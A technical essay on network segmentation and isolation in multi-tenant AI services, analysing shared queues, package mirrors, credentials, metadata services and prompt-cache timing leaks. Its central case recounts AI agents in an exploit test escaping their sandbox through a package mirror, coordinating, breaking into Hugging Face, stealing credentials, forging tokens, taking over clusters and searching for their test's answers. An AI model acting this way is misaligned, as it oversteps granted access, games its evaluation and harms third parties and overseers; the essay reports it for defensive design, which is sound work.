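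The researchers acknowledge that a compromised program could skip the library's checks, and they consider the library a weaker boundary than a sidecar in a separate process. The difference is smaller than it sounds, because Istio advises operators to treat a sidecar as compromised if its program is. The library also checks only incoming requests, so an attacker who disables it in the upload worker makes the worker accept more requests, which is of little use to someone who already controls it. The rules that confine the worker are in the kernel and in the libraries of the programs it calls.

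A disadvantage of Meshlib is that the receiving program's own framework parses every request before the library can refuse it. If that framework has a flaw, any caller the kernel admits can try to exploit it, even one whose requests the library would always refuse. A proxy in front of the program would parse a malformed request first and might reject it. The slower proxy may therefore be the better choice for a program that receives requests from a component as exposed as the upload worker.

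## Permitted connections and shared services as routes for an attack

The third premise of the containment argument is that an attack does not spread through permitted connections. Shared services make this premise hard to satisfy because they exist to pass files, requests or measurements between otherwise unrelated components.

### Who opens a connection and which way harm travels

A network rule specifies who may open a connection, but an attack can arrive in the reply as well as in the request. An attacker can also get from one component to another when the two have no connection. They can leave something in a store for the other component to collect, like the malicious file planted in the weight store. They can also make a component connect somewhere on their behalf, as in the MLflow attacks, and so gain that component's network access in addition to their own.

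| Shared service | What passes through it | How an attack can cross |
|---|---|---|
| Model or file store | Files that one component writes and others load | A planted file runs code in the component that loads it |
| Queue | Requests waiting for a free server, and their results | An attacker with access to the queue reads or changes other tenants' requests |
| Package mirror | Software packages copied from the internet | A replaced package runs wherever a component installs it, or the mirror fetches from an address the attacker chose |
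| Monitoring system | Measurements from every component | A malformed measurement lets the attacker take over a system that can connect to everything |

A package mirror is an internal server that keeps copies of public software packages, so that components can install software without internet access. If the operator of the example service adds one and lets all eight components install from it, the service has nine components, 22 permitted connections and 72 possible pairs. If attacks travel only from caller to called component, the number of reachable pairs rises from 17 to 25, because each of the eight can now reach the mirror. But if an attacker who controls the mirror can replace a package that the others install, all 72 pairs become reachable, even though the rules still block 50 direct connections.

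### Replicate's shared queue

In early 2024, a queue linked the tenants of Replicate, a company that runs customers' models. Wiz's *The risk in malicious AI models* describes how researchers uploaded a model container with hidden code and gained control of it. The container was fairly well confined, since its pod had no special privileges on the node and no credential for the Kubernetes API, and Replicate let model code connect only to the services it needed.

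The pod also contained a helper program that gave the model its instructions and communicated with the rest of Replicate. *Shared network vulnerability disclosure*, by Replicate employees nickstenning, philandstuff and zeke, explains that the company trusted the helper but not the model, and had missed that the two shared a network. The model container could therefore read the helper's unencrypted traffic, including its connection to a queue running on Redis, a common data store. The queue required a password that the researchers didn't have, so they inserted commands into the connection that the helper had already logged in to.

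The queue held requests from many customers, each with its prompt and an address for progress notifications. The researchers changed that address on a request they had sent from another of their own accounts. They received both the prompt and the answer, and showed that they could alter the answer. Rules about which pods may connect to the queue could not have prevented this, because the pod needed that connection to work.

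On 2 February 2024, Replicate removed the privileges that let model containers read and insert raw network traffic. By 20 February it was encrypting all internal traffic from model pods. It found no evidence that anyone else had exploited the flaw.

Both fixes protect the route to the queue but leave customers sharing it. *Breaking Out Of The AI Cage* (Ben Sasson, 2025) describes how researchers found Replicate's task queue again, this time after a flaw let them out of a container and onto the node's file system.

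Sharing a queue also exposes every tenant to flaws in the queue's software. iTnews' *Ancient, critical "RediShell" bug menaces thousands of servers* describes a flaw, about 13 years old, that let anyone logged in to a Redis server run their own code on it. A tenant with a permitted connection and a valid password could have used the flaw to take over a queue running on Redis.

### OpenAI's package mirror

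In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandboxes through a package mirror. According to OpenAI's technical report, the models were running as agents, programs that work through a task on their own with tools such as a command line. Their task was ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit software vulnerabilities. OpenAI had switched off some of the models' usual safeguards to measure their full abilities.

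Each agent ran in its own container without internet access. The agents still had to install software, so OpenAI let them connect to an internal mirror running JFrog Artifactory. Many containers logged in to the mirror with the same credential. The mirror could connect to the internet because it had to fetch packages.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents use a request-forgery flaw in the mirror to reach the internet |
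| 26 June | Agents exploit a flaw in the mirror's login system to turn the shared credential into an administrator's |
| 4–6 July | The mirror fails under the agents' traffic; OpenAI discovers the compromise, rebuilds the mirror, removes the shared credential from new workloads and blocks the vulnerable functions |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet through the rebuilt mirror |
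| 9 July | OpenAI's outbound controls refuse an agent's direct connection to the internet; the agent gets out through the mirror |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into the systems of Hugging Face |
| 19 July | Agents take over a node and a Kubernetes cluster at OpenAI; OpenAI begins stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI denies all outbound access from the sandboxes and blocks the mirror, which it later removes |

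The events of 9 July show that the second premise can hold when the third fails. The agent had already gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox, but it could not switch off the rule that denied it internet access. The outbound controls worked as OpenAI had built them to. The agent still reached the internet by exploiting a flaw in the mirror, which it had permission to call and which made the connection for it.

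OpenAI's first repair also worked against the flaws it addressed. On 6 July the rebuilt mirror rejected three attempts to reach outside addresses. OpenAI had it online within six hours of opening a security incident, but agents got past it less than two days later through a flaw nobody had reported. Quick patches are necessary, but they can't make a mirror safe against an attacker who finds new flaws at that pace. JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) nevertheless concludes from the incident that the speed of repair is now the leading factor in security. In September the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026) relayed reports that attackers were exploiting another flaw in Artifactory.

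An attack could also spread from the mirror to the components that used it. From 9 July, agents exploited a flaw to make the mirror save their own container image under the name of a trusted one. Any machine that then requested the trusted image would have received and run the agents' code. OpenAI found no evidence that this happened. In such an attack, the victim would have opened the connection itself and made an ordinary request.

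On 19 July, agents escaped from one of the mirror's containers to the node it ran on. In a separate run, other agents found a signing key that earlier agents had left in the mirror's readable storage. They used the key to become administrators of the mirror and then of the Kubernetes cluster. They also created load balancers, which may have exposed some internal systems to the internet. By then the agents could change the network boundary as well as pass through it, so the second premise no longer held either.

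### OpenAI's hardening plan

OpenAI acknowledges that its ban on direct internet access "proved insufficient when workloads can reach and exploit shared services". Its plan bars high-risk workloads from internet access, whether direct or through another component, except to a service that holds cached internet content for specific workflows. Other research workloads can get live internet access through that service only on a case-by-case basis. OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the shared services that remain.

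High-risk code must run in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network rules, one at the sandbox and one in the wider cluster. Other controls are supposed to prevent a compromised workload or service from changing its own network boundary or creating a new way out, as the agents did with the load balancers.

The plan addresses the routes the agents used, but the evidence that it works comes only from OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined the agents' conduct but not the planned fixes.

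### Separate instances

An operator can split other shared services by tenant or trust level, as with the weight store. With a separate queue for each customer, the Replicate researchers would have found only their own requests. Separate mirrors would have kept OpenAI's agents apart from each other, but each mirror would still have been a route to the internet. The copies also have the same software flaws, and someone has to run and patch each copy.

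An operator can easily leave a path between segments by accident. Suppose the operator of the example service runs one package mirror for each tenant and a third for the four shared components. An attacker in model server A could take over the weight store, then the third mirror, and then the monitoring system when it installs a package. From there the attacker could connect to everything. A better design builds the software into the container images before deployment, so that running components need no mirror. The system that builds the images then needs the same protection as the mirror did.

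### Read-only access

Model servers only need to read weights, so the weight store can refuse uploads from them. An attacker in model server A would then have to exploit a flaw in the weight store itself to plant a file for model server B. But the upload worker still needs write access, and it is the component most exposed to malicious files.

When a mirror fetches packages on demand, a request for a package can make it connect to the internet and save what it receives, even if the user has read-only access. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-65925* (2026), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's catalogue, describes a request-forgery flaw in Artifactory that an attacker could exploit with only read access. Wijk and colleagues found that the permissions needed to install packages were enough for OpenAI's agents to leave each other messages.

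Jason Keirstead, the chief technology officer of LangGuard AI, told The Stack that the agents didn't need a caching proxy. They could have asked a person or another agent to put packages in a read-only location. A plain file server that never fetches anything can't easily become a relay to the internet. This would slow the agents down, and a malicious package that got past whoever checked it would still run wherever an agent installed it.

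### Request-level rules

A proxy, or the service itself, can allow some operations on a connection and refuse others. For agents that only install software, a rule could permit package downloads and refuse uploads, administrative functions and requests for new login tokens. Such a rule would probably have blocked the attack of 26 June, which used an old function for renewing tokens.

Istio's warning that a proxy and the program behind it may interpret a request differently applies here too. The mirror's image flaw was the same kind of mismatch within one program, which interpreted a request one way when deciding where to save the image and another way when deciding where to fetch it from. A filter also can't stop attacks on the download function itself or downloads of malicious packages, because both look like ordinary requests.

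### One-way transfer

A data diode is a hardware link that can physically carry data in only one direction. Keirstead said that putting sandboxes behind a data diode is standard practice in high-security tests. An operator could send packages into the sandbox through the diode, and an agent inside could not send data back through it, whatever flaws it found. Ordinary TCP connections need traffic in both directions, so the operator has to install special software at each end.

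A malicious package can still enter through the diode and cause damage inside. The test results also have to get out, and an agent could hide other data in them. A diode would not work between the gateway and a model server, because the model's answers have to travel back to users.

Ordinary network rules can provide part of the same protection if the operator carefully chooses which component opens each connection. In the example service, the monitoring system calls the other seven components to collect measurements, so an attacker who takes it over can connect to all of them. If the components send their measurements to the monitoring system instead, it needs no outgoing connections within the service. A malformed measurement can still compromise it, but the attacker can't open a connection from there to anything else. If attacks otherwise travel only from caller to called component, this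 change reduces the number of reachable pairs from 56 to 17. The remaining risk is that the attacker uses the monitoring system to send a harmful acknowledgement to a component with a flaw in the code that reads it.

### Outbound allow-lists

An outbound allow-list specifies the internet destinations that a component may connect to. Shared services need their own lists, because a component that can misuse a shared service gains that service's access. If a network rule had limited OpenAI's mirror to the package sites it copied from, the mirror could not have fetched the public bug-tracking page that agents reached on 8 July.

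Package sites accept uploads from the public, so a connection approved for downloading packages may also let an attacker send data out. Between 9 and 13 July, agents stored files and stolen credentials in someone else's account on an outside platform for software packages and container images. An approved site may also run its users' programs. On 26 May, agents in an unrelated workload with controlled web access set up a relay on Hugging Face's hosting for small applications, then sent a Google search through it. Cached copies avoid both problems because the component never contacts the outside site. With live access, even a rule that permits only downloads leaves a small gap, because an attacker can put stolen data in the address of a page they request.

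### Old design fault or new capability?

Security engineers and AI researchers disagree about what the OpenAI incident demonstrates. In *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, Horatau (2026) calls it "a classic security isolation/segregation failure". Every agent could reach a component with internet access, and Horatau argues that sandbox designers have known for decades to expect a breakout and limit the damage. Horatau attributes most of what OpenAI presents as the models' capability to the models and their environment together. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor quoted in Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, says the agents didn't invent a wholly new method of hacking.

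Others think the attackers were the new element. OpenAI calls the incident the first known case of a group of automated agents carrying out an unauthorised attack. Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, had expected a few agents to have escaped separately. Instead, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart were working together, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Joshua Saxe, a security entrepreneur formerly at Meta, told Scientific American that such tests had been normal for years and that the change was in the models' capability. But Saxe also thought OpenAI should probably have cut the test environment off from the outside world entirely.

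The two explanations cover different parts of the escape. The design determined where the agents could get out, and a human intruder with the same access could in principle have used the same route. The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind* reports that researchers considered the techniques used against Hugging Face old and within reach of any capable human team. On OpenAI's side, though, the agents found several previously unknown flaws in a commercial product within weeks and got past a fix in two days. An earlier model might never have found the way out, leaving the design fault unnoticed.

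This pace most affects an operator's estimates of how likely each component is to be compromised. The three-step route from the upload worker to vector store B had a 0.1% chance of success when each component had a 10% chance of an exploitable weakness. At 80% each, the chance is 51%. As attackers get better at finding unknown flaws, an operator can rely less on a long path to protect tenant B's documents, and it matters more whether a path exists at all.

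## Credentials that open other segments

A stolen credential can add paths to tenant B's documents that the network rules don't show, so an operator who lists every permitted connection between components can still miss some. The fourth premise of the containment argument is that nothing an attacker learns in one segment opens a route into another. AI agents violated this premise several times in a row at Hugging Face in July 2026, and the company published an unusually detailed record of how.

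### Workload identity and the control plane

A *workload identity* is a credential that a program, rather than a person, uses to prove which component it is. Kubernetes places one, a signed token, in every pod by default (Delinea, *Every credential was a read*, 2026). The operator decides what the token's holder may do, such as read the password to vector store B.

The most powerful permissions are those for the control plane, mainly the Kubernetes API and the cloud provider's API. An attacker with enough of these permissions needs no connection to vector store B, because they can copy its disk, start their own pod that receives its password, or delete the network policy that protects it.

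Network rules can't close the Kubernetes API or a cloud provider's APIs to everyone. Each node calls the Kubernetes API to find out which pods to run, and engineers and deployment tools call it to make changes. Cloud providers offer their APIs over the internet because customers call them from many locations. These APIs therefore rely mainly on the caller's credential, and by default they accept a stolen one from any address that can connect, regardless of the network rules around the component it was stolen from.

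Suppose an engineer once let the example service's upload worker start conversion jobs, so its token can create pods in the "shared" namespace. The network policies let the worker connect only to the weight store and the name service, so an attacker in the worker can't call the Kubernetes API from there. But the attacker can make the worker return its token in an error message about a failed upload. If the API has a public address, the attacker can then use the token from their own computer to create a pod with the monitoring system's label. The policies let that pod connect to every component the monitoring system can. The worker's reachable set grows from one component to six without any connection violating the network policies.

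To include such routes, the operator has to keep track of the credentials an attacker holds as well as the components they control. If *C*ₙ is the set of components under the attacker's control after *n* rounds and *K*ₙ is the set of credentials found in them, then

*C*ₙ₊₁ = *C*ₙ ∪ { *v* : some *u* in *C*ₙ can connect to *v*, and *v* accepts a credential in *K*ₙ }.

After each round, the operator adds the credentials stored in the new components to *K* and repeats until nothing changes. The starting set should include the attacker's own computer, since it can connect to every public interface. If a credential lets its holder create pods or change rules, the operator must also add the connections this would open.

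### The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

After leaving OpenAI's sandbox through a package mirror, the agents searched Hugging Face's systems for the answers to their test. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* counts 17,613 actions between 9 and 13 July, in about 6,280 groups. Most of them failed, according to Fortune (2026). Delinea attributes only 271 actions, about 1.5%, to the phases that reached internal systems.

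The agents crossed the main boundaries on 11 July, when they carried out 7,677 of the actions.

| Boundary | Time on 11 July (UTC) | How the agents crossed it |
|---|---|---|
| Worker that processes datasets | 04:38 | A flaw in how the worker read files |
| Node | 19:53 | A new pod with access to the node's disk |
| Cluster secrets | 20:23 to 21:32 | Control of the node and newly issued tokens |
| Company's private network | 21:23 | A stolen key for adding machines |
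| Other clusters | 22:43 | An administrator credential shared across clusters |

The first time comes from OpenAI, and the others come from Hugging Face's timeline, as relayed by Delinea and by noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

### From an uploaded dataset to the node

Hugging Face users describe their datasets in a configuration file, which a worker in the production cluster reads. The agents first tried to make the worker fetch network addresses, including the cloud metadata service, but an allow-list blocked every attempt. They then pointed the configuration at files on the worker. The allow-list covered only remote addresses, so the worker opened its own settings and returned them, including cloud keys and a database password.

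Network rules and narrower permissions would not have stopped this file read, because the worker had to accept users' datasets, the results left through the same public service that displays datasets, and a program can normally read its own settings. Hugging Face had to fix the code that read the configuration. It could have limited the loss by keeping passwords and keys out of the worker's settings.

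A second flaw let the agents run code, which OpenAI says they did on 41 workers. Each infected worker checked a public Hugging Face dataset for new commands every five seconds and uploaded its results there. An outbound allow-list that included Hugging Face's site would have let this traffic through but blocked the outside relay services that the agents also used.

The agents used a worker to get the node's credentials from the metadata service, then authenticated to the Kubernetes API as the node. OpenAI reports that one agent could read only its own node and pod, and that the API denied its requests for secrets. Other agents got further by requesting tokens from the API for a storage driver, a program that attaches disks to pods. The driver had permission to create pods anywhere in the cluster, and no admission control rejected pods that mounted the node's disk. The agents created such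 a pod, took full control of the node and spread to eleven nodes.

Either kind of control could have closed this route. A rule blocking access to the metadata service would have kept the worker from getting the node's credentials, and a narrower permission for the storage driver would have made its tokens much less useful. Admission control could also have rejected the new pod.

Six minutes after taking over the node, the agents logged in to an internal database with the password from the worker's settings. The worker presumably needed that database, so a network rule between components would have allowed the connection. A database account with access to fewer records would have reduced what the agents could read.

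### The secret with 136 keys

Kubernetes stores passwords and keys in objects called secrets. The agents read several of them, including one that held 136 keys. A network rule could not have prevented this without cutting the node off from the Kubernetes API, which the node needs to work. Hugging Face could have divided the keys among many secrets and let each component read only its own. Dividing the keys alone would have achieved little, because an identity with permission to read every secret in the cluster could still read them all.

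A dedicated secrets store has the same weakness if one identity can read all of it. On 19 July, agents inside OpenAI's systems used stolen cloud credentials to read 956 secrets from such a store.

### The private network and the other clusters

One of the 136 keys let its holder add machines to Hugging Face's private network, which runs on Tailscale's software. Such a network can connect approved machines anywhere, including in another company's data centre. Tailscale (2026) reports that the key was reusable and that the agents enrolled 181 machines with it. Each machine received the same access as an automated test machine.

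According to OpenAI, Hugging Face had network-level protection around its code repositories. The agents got past it by enrolling a sandbox run by another company's customer in the private network, then downloaded four private repositories. A rule that admits members of the private network can't keep out an attacker who has a key for enrolling machines in it. A key that worked only once, or only from Hugging Face's own test machines, would have prevented most or all of these enrolments.

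Hugging Face also ran several clusters, each with its own Kubernetes API, so taking over one should not have given the agents control of another. But an internal broker that provided access to the clusters used the same credential for all of them, and Hugging Face had mistakenly given that credential administrator rights. Delinea reports that the agents gained administrative control of two clusters within one second, and of most of the other clusters where the credential had the same rights.

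The broker had to connect to the clusters, so network rules between them would not have helped. A rule limiting who could call the broker might have slowed the agents down. A separate credential for each cluster, with limited permissions, would have confined them much more reliably. According to OpenAI, the agents went from running code in one worker to having administrative access on several clusters in under 13 hours.

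### Where the two companies' accounts differ

OpenAI and Hugging Face describe the reach across clusters differently. OpenAI's summary mentions administrator-level access to one cluster and a privileged pod in another. It also mentions a list of about 54 clusters and other destinations that the broker advertised. Hugging Face's account, as relayed by Delinea, describes administrative control of at least two clusters and probably more. Elsewhere, OpenAI's report refers to administrative access across multiple clusters, so the companies may differ mostly in how they count them.

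The accounts conflict more clearly about customers' files. The agents had stolen a key that Hugging Face used to sign identity tokens, so they could forge valid ones. Delinea says Hugging Face saw the forged tokens used only to read the agents' own datasets, and that the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets of test solutions. OpenAI reports that an agent used a forged token to download a private 731-megabyte file from a user's account. The file belonged to a cybersecurity test, so it may have been in one of the five datasets, but the two accounts of how the forged tokens were used can't both be complete. OpenAI wrote later and had its own records of the agents' work, so its account is probably more reliable here.

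The accounts of what happened in the code repositories are easier to reconcile. noze reports Hugging Face's finding that nobody made unauthorised commits or branches. OpenAI says an agent changed a private repository, proposed the change for review and triggered an automated test. The branch then disappeared without being merged, so a review of the repository's final state could have missed this activity.

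There is less independent evidence. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* reconstructs the attack from public traces and also reports that agents searched the company's Slack for information about their test.

### What survived and what Hugging Face rebuilt

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) found no tampering with public models, datasets or hosted applications, and its checks of container images and published packages found no problems. The agents read the internal database but did not change it, and network records showed no bulk copying. The agents sent their destructive requests to the cloud provider's API in a test mode that changes nothing, and the node's permissions would have blocked the changes anyway.

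The clean-up went far beyond the systems the agents had entered. Hugging Face rebuilt the compromised nodes, shut down the broker to rebuild it, and wiped and rebuilt a core cluster as a precaution. It also replaced its infrastructure credentials, including those on clusters the agents had never accessed. When many systems share a stolen credential, the owner can't easily rule out that the thief used it on any one of them.

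### The cloud metadata service

A program on a rented cloud machine often needs a credential for the cloud provider's API, for example to read files from storage. Storing one on every machine would be risky, so providers offer a metadata service at a fixed address, usually 169.254.169.254. A program can request temporary credentials for the machine's role from this service without a password, because only programs on that machine can reach it.

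This works well when the machine runs one application. A Kubernetes node runs many pods, and each of them can get the node's credentials unless the operator prevents it. In the example service, the upload worker could get the same credentials as the software that manages the node. The credentials also work from other machines until they expire. Everywan reports that on 11 July the agents spent about six hours using credentials taken from Hugging Face's metadata service, connecting from outside addresses.

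AWS's security groups and subnet access lists do not filter requests to the metadata service. The service's address is in a range reserved for communication with directly attached equipment, and AWS's equipment on the host answers the requests, so they never cross the customer's network.

Operators can restrict access in two other ways. Hatagale recommends both in *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)*:

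- **A hop limit.** The newer version of AWS's service requires a caller to obtain a session token before asking for credentials. The operator makes this version compulsory and limits the reply to one network hop. The reply reaches the node but expires before the node can forward it to a pod.
- **A rule on the node.** The network plugin drops packets from pods to the metadata address. With default deny for outgoing traffic, the operator only has to leave the address off the list of permitted destinations.

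Neither measure reliably covers pods that use the node's network address, so admission control should reject untrusted pods that request it. Hatagale suggests starting a temporary pod and checking that it can't get credentials.

In 2024, Wiz recommended blocking pods from accessing the metadata service. Hugging Face may have done this in the service Wiz tested, but its dataset workers could still reach the metadata service in July 2026. According to noze, Hugging Face blocked access for all pods only after the intrusion.

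### Short-lived credentials for each component

Once pods can't use the node's credentials, each component needs its own. Tailscale describes how a test machine could have joined the private network without a stored key. The machine requests a signed statement of its identity from its cloud platform and sends it to Tailscale. Tailscale checks the signature and grants the access configured for that identity. With the right settings, this works only from the test system, so an attacker has no reusable key to take to other machines.

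For services that still require a password, an operator can use a vault that creates a temporary one on request. Another option is a proxy that adds the password to each request, so the component never sees it. An attacker in the component can still send requests through the proxy, but can't steal the password to use elsewhere. Tailscale, which sells such a proxy, believes one would have kept the 136 keys out of reach. It says most of its customers haven't looked at the product yet.

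Short-lived credentials help most after the attacker has lost access to the component. The agents used the broker's credential about an hour after they read it. A credential valid for 15 minutes, the shortest AWS allows for temporary credentials of this kind, would have expired by then. But they used the network key within minutes. They could also have requested fresh credentials while they controlled the node.

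Token expiry also doesn't help against a stolen signing key, because the thief can keep issuing new tokens. Hatagale recommends keeping such keys in a separate service or hardware device that signs tokens but never releases the key. Permission to request signatures must still be narrow, because anyone who has it can pose as anyone whose tokens the service will sign.

### Mutual authentication

With mutual authentication, both ends of a connection prove their identity, whereas on an ordinary encrypted website only the server does. Each component has a private key and a certificate, a signed document that links the key to the component's name. When model server B connects to vector store B, it signs data unique to that connection. The store checks the signature and certificate, and the model server checks the store's in the same way.

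The private key never crosses the network, so an attacker can't collect it by reading traffic. The components also don't need a shared password like the one in the Hugging Face worker's settings. But a flaw that lets an attacker read the worker's files could expose a private key stored there. Moving the key to a proxy on the node, as Istio's ambient mode does, prevents that. An attacker who controls model server B can still connect as model server B, so the store should accept only the requests that server needs to make.

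### Separate clusters and cloud accounts

If each tenant has its own cluster, an attacker who becomes an administrator of tenant A's cluster can't create pods in tenant B's. Separate cloud accounts similarly protect tenant B's disks, storage keys and security groups. But the operator has more clusters to patch, and deployment and monitoring tools still need access to all of them. If those tools use one credential everywhere, they can recreate the weakness of Hugging Face's broker.

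Suppose an operator runs ten clusters, each with an independent 2% chance per year that an attacker steals the administrator credential stored there. If each cluster has a different credential, the expected loss is 10 × 0.02 = 0.2 clusters a year. If all ten store the same credential, the chance that at least one copy leaks is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%, and any leak exposes all ten. The expected loss is then about 1.8 clusters a year, nine times as many. The 2% is invented, but sharing a credential raises the expected loss at any similar rate.

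### Keeping workers away from the control plane

Most workers never need to call the Kubernetes API. In the example service, none of the eight components does, so the operator can configure Kubernetes not to place an API token in their pods. The network policies should also leave the API off the list of permitted destinations. Delinea reports that the agents at Hugging Face tried both the API's internal address and its public one, so the operator should also limit access to the public address, for example to the company's deployment system.

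These measures protect against a compromised pod but not a compromised node, because the node has to call the API. The operator can reduce that risk by limiting what programs on the node can do through the API. The storage driver at Hugging Face needed to attach disks, but it is hard to see why it also needed to create pods across the whole cluster.

### Does identity make network segmentation unnecessary?

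Some security engineers prefer to control access by identity rather than network location, because pods move between nodes and change addresses while a component's identity stays the same. An identity-based rule can also specify what the caller may do. Much of the commentary on the Hugging Face intrusion also emphasizes identity. noze concludes that the chain of attacks depended more on identities than on faulty code. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* says that exposed service credentials "did the heavy lifting" and recommends least privilege and short-lived credentials.

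Delinea, which sells identity software, goes further and argues that authorisation limited the damage. It lists five controls that stopped the agents and classes four of them as authorisation decisions. One of those four protected the main production database, which the agents never managed to connect to. Hugging Face had put it behind a private link and a list of permitted addresses, but both are network restrictions. OpenAI says the agents stole production database credentials but doesn't say which database they were for. If they were for this one, the network restrictions kept the agents out even though they had the credentials.

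An attacker can also get past identity checks by exploiting a flaw like those in vLLM and Triton in the software that performs the checks, unless a network rule blocks the connection first.

Hugging Face had already adopted a network that granted access according to each machine's identity. Tailscale's *Hugging Face adopts zero trust networking to protect critical machine-learning tooling* presented the company as a customer before the intrusion. Anyone with the stolen key could obtain the identity of a test machine. The agents exploited no flaw in Tailscale's software, but Tailscale says "we should have been able to prevent it anyway."

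Even a well-segmented network needs logins on its internal services. The researchers who got past SAP's network restrictions found file shares and an installation server that gave access to anyone who could connect. At Hugging Face, the agents crossed several boundaries over connections that had to be open, and better network rules would have left most of those connections open.

The two kinds of control are most useful when a request has to satisfy both. The agents used the node's credentials from computers at outside hosting companies and enrolled outside machines as test machines. Delinea says the credentials were always valid but always used from the wrong place. If the cloud API had accepted the node's credentials only from Hugging Face's own network, the agents could not have used them from those outside computers. Hugging Face now plans to restrict where its credentials work and to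 flag tokens used from unexpected places.

Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of getting a network path to a component and a 5% chance of stealing a valid credential for it. If the two are independent, the chance of getting both is 0.25%. At Hugging Face they were far from independent, because the secret with 136 keys contained both the key to the private network and the administrator credential for the clusters. To get the protection of two controls, an operator has to store the credentials that grant access to the network separately from those that work inside it, and make sure no single component can read both.

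## What components share besides the network

The fifth premise of the containment argument is that separated components share nothing but the network. Few AI services fully satisfy it, because letting tenants share expensive GPUs saves operators money. Two tenants may share a running program, a node's kernel, a GPU or the fast links between machines. Network policies can't block an attack that spreads through any of these.

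### One engine for many tenants

In the example service, each tenant has its own model server and therefore its own copy of a model in GPU memory. This wastes memory if many small tenants use fine-tuned variants of the same model. LoRA, a fine-tuning technique, stores the changes to the model in a separate file called an adapter, which is typically less than 1% of the base model's size, according to Ray's *Multi-LoRA deployment*. One inference engine can then keep a single copy of the base model in memory and apply the adapter specified in each request.

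Network rules can't divide the inference engine's memory, so an attacker who takes over the engine through a flaw like those in vLLM and Triton can read every tenant's prompts, answers and adapters.

The tenants also depend on the same controls. vLLM's *Security* warns that an access key protects only some of the server's functions. Anyone who can connect can still pause the server for every tenant or replace the model's weights. These functions use the same port as ordinary prompts, so the operator needs a proxy that forwards only the requests users are supposed to make. vLLM can also load new adapters while it runs, but its documentation advises against this in production outside "an isolated, fully trusted environment".

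Data can leak between tenants even if nobody takes over the engine. Engines process several users' requests together in a batch, and many save memory by rounding numbers to a lower precision. The rounding needs a scale that fits the largest number, so if the engine calculates one scale for the whole batch, one user's data can slightly change another's results. *Quantamination* (Foerster, 2026) shows that an attacker can use this effect to steal data from other requests in the batch. At least four of the most popular machine-learning frameworks share a scale across requests by default or allow it. Calculating a separate scale for each request removes this connection between users.

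### How a prompt cache reveals other users' prompts

A language model processes a prompt as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The intermediate results it calculates for each token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so if two prompts start with the same text, the engine can reuse the results for that shared prefix. vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching* explains that the engine divides each prompt into blocks and gives each block a fingerprint calculated from its tokens and all the earlier ones. When a new prompt produces a fingerprint that the engine has stored, the engine skips the calculation for that block.

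An answer starts sooner when somebody has recently sent a prompt with the same beginning. A user who guesses the beginning of such a prompt learns from the unusually quick answer that the guess was right. With enough guesses, an attacker may be able to reconstruct more of that prompt. The attacker needs only an account and the connection to the gateway that every user has.

In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 17 commercial providers in September and October 2024. They sent a random prompt of about 5,000 tokens from one account, then used another account to send a prompt with the same first 95%. They compared 250 response times for these matching prompts with 250 for entirely new ones, and counted a difference only if chance would produce it less than once in a hundred million tests. Eight providers cached prompts, and seven of them shared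 a cache among all their customers. At least five made changes after Gu and colleagues told them about the findings.

Most providers now keep a separate cache for each customer account, but a gateway can undo this separation. OpenRouter forwards its customers' requests to many model providers and by default uses its own account with each one, so each provider treats all OpenRouter users as one customer. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) tested three providers in late 2025 and found that all of them kept direct customers' caches separate. Through OpenRouter, Groq's usage figures showed a 100% cache hit rate between two different users, and response times at Fireworks also clearly revealed sharing. At OpenAI, only 4.8% of requests hit the other user's entries. The sharing disappeared when users supplied their own provider keys. The gateway in the example service would cause the same problem if it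 sent both tenants' prompts to an outside model through one account.

Gu's team and Fahey both used random text they had sent themselves, so they showed that the caches were shared but did not recover anyone's real prompts. According to *CacheSolidarity* (Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2026), the difference in response time that an attacker relies on grows with the length of the prefix and the size of the model. It shrinks on faster GPUs and disappears on a busy server, where requests wait in the queue for longer than the time the cache saves.

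Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Isonomy*, measured the leak on a cluster of up to eight model servers. They used a scale from 0 (guessing) to 1 (certainty) to score how well an attacker could do from one response time. Without protection, the score reached 0.98, meaning the attacker was right 99% of the time. But a match of 2,048 tokens saved only 20 to 40 milliseconds, and across all load levels the attacker could not distinguish it from ordinary delays. On a busy service, the leak is therefore better suited to checking whether somebody has sent a particular long document than to reading a short message word by word.

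Pennas and colleagues also estimated how often prompts contain personal information that an attacker could steal. They found it in 19 to 27% of prompts in three collections of real conversations, and in 76% of prompts in a fourth collection, of training instructions. The 76% figure is probably misleading, because their software counts any name or date, including those in questions about public figures.

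### What separate caches cost

The gateway separates the caches in vLLM by adding a secret value, called a salt, to each request. The salt changes the fingerprint of the first block and therefore of every later block, so requests with different salts never match. With one salt per tenant, a user of tenant A can no longer detect tenant B's prompts.

vLLM's documentation says that this protects users "without compromising performance", but measurements contradict it. When tenants send the same text, the engine has to process it once for each of them. Sun and Xiao found that separate caches for each account kept 94.5% of the throughput of a fully shared cache when most repetition was within an account, and 80.2% when accounts often repeated each other's text. Yan and Zhang (2026), in *Mirage*, report that isolation made the median wait for the first token about 45% longer on a 14-billion-parameter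 model at moderate load.

Both pairs of researchers propose alternatives to separate caches, so they have some incentive to make separation look inefficient. Their results are still compatible, because the performance lost depends mainly on how much text the tenants have in common. Tenants A and B have their own instructions and documents, so they would lose little.

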